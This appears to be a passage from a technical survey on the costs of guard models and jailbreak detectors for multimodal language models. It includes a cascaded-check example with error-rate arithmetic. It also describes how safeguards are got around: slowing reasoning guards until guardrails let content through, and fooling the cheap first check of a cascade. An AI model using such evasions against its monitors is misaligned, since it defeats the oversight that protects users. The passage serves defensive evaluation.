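A separate guard model, by contrast, can take up a lot of memory. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the 11 billion parameters of Llama Guard 3 Vision take up about 20 GiB, more than Qwen2.5-VL-7B used in total. However, several models can share one guard model, and a small detector such as the GPT-2 version of MLLM-Protector needs only about a quarter of a gigabyte.

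Activation-based detectors can require the least extra computation, since the model computes its activations anyway. *Safe responses matter* describes one that uses them to judge the output in a single pass, with no additional queries. FlowGuard, also activation-based, requires more computation because it needs three short runs of the protected model for each input. Among external detectors, JailGuard requires especially heavy computation because it needs several full answers.

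Guard models that write out their reasoning are slower than those that give only a label, and an attacker can exploit this. *From Shield to Target* (2026) reports that attackers without access to any model's weights could slow guarded AI agents by a factor of up to 148, and that some guardrails let content through when they ran out of resources.

An operator can save money by running a cheap check on every request and an expensive one only on the requests it flags. In the example of a million requests, the second check would run on 50,900 of them, about 5%. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would cut the false alarms from 49,950 to about 2,500 and raise precision from 1.9% to 27%. Recall would fall from 95% to 90%. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because both checks are likely to flag some of the same harmless requests, such as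 a question about shoplifting.

The arrangement also lets an attacker avoid the better check by fooling the one that takes less compute, which was the weakness of Bayoumi and colleagues' early gate.
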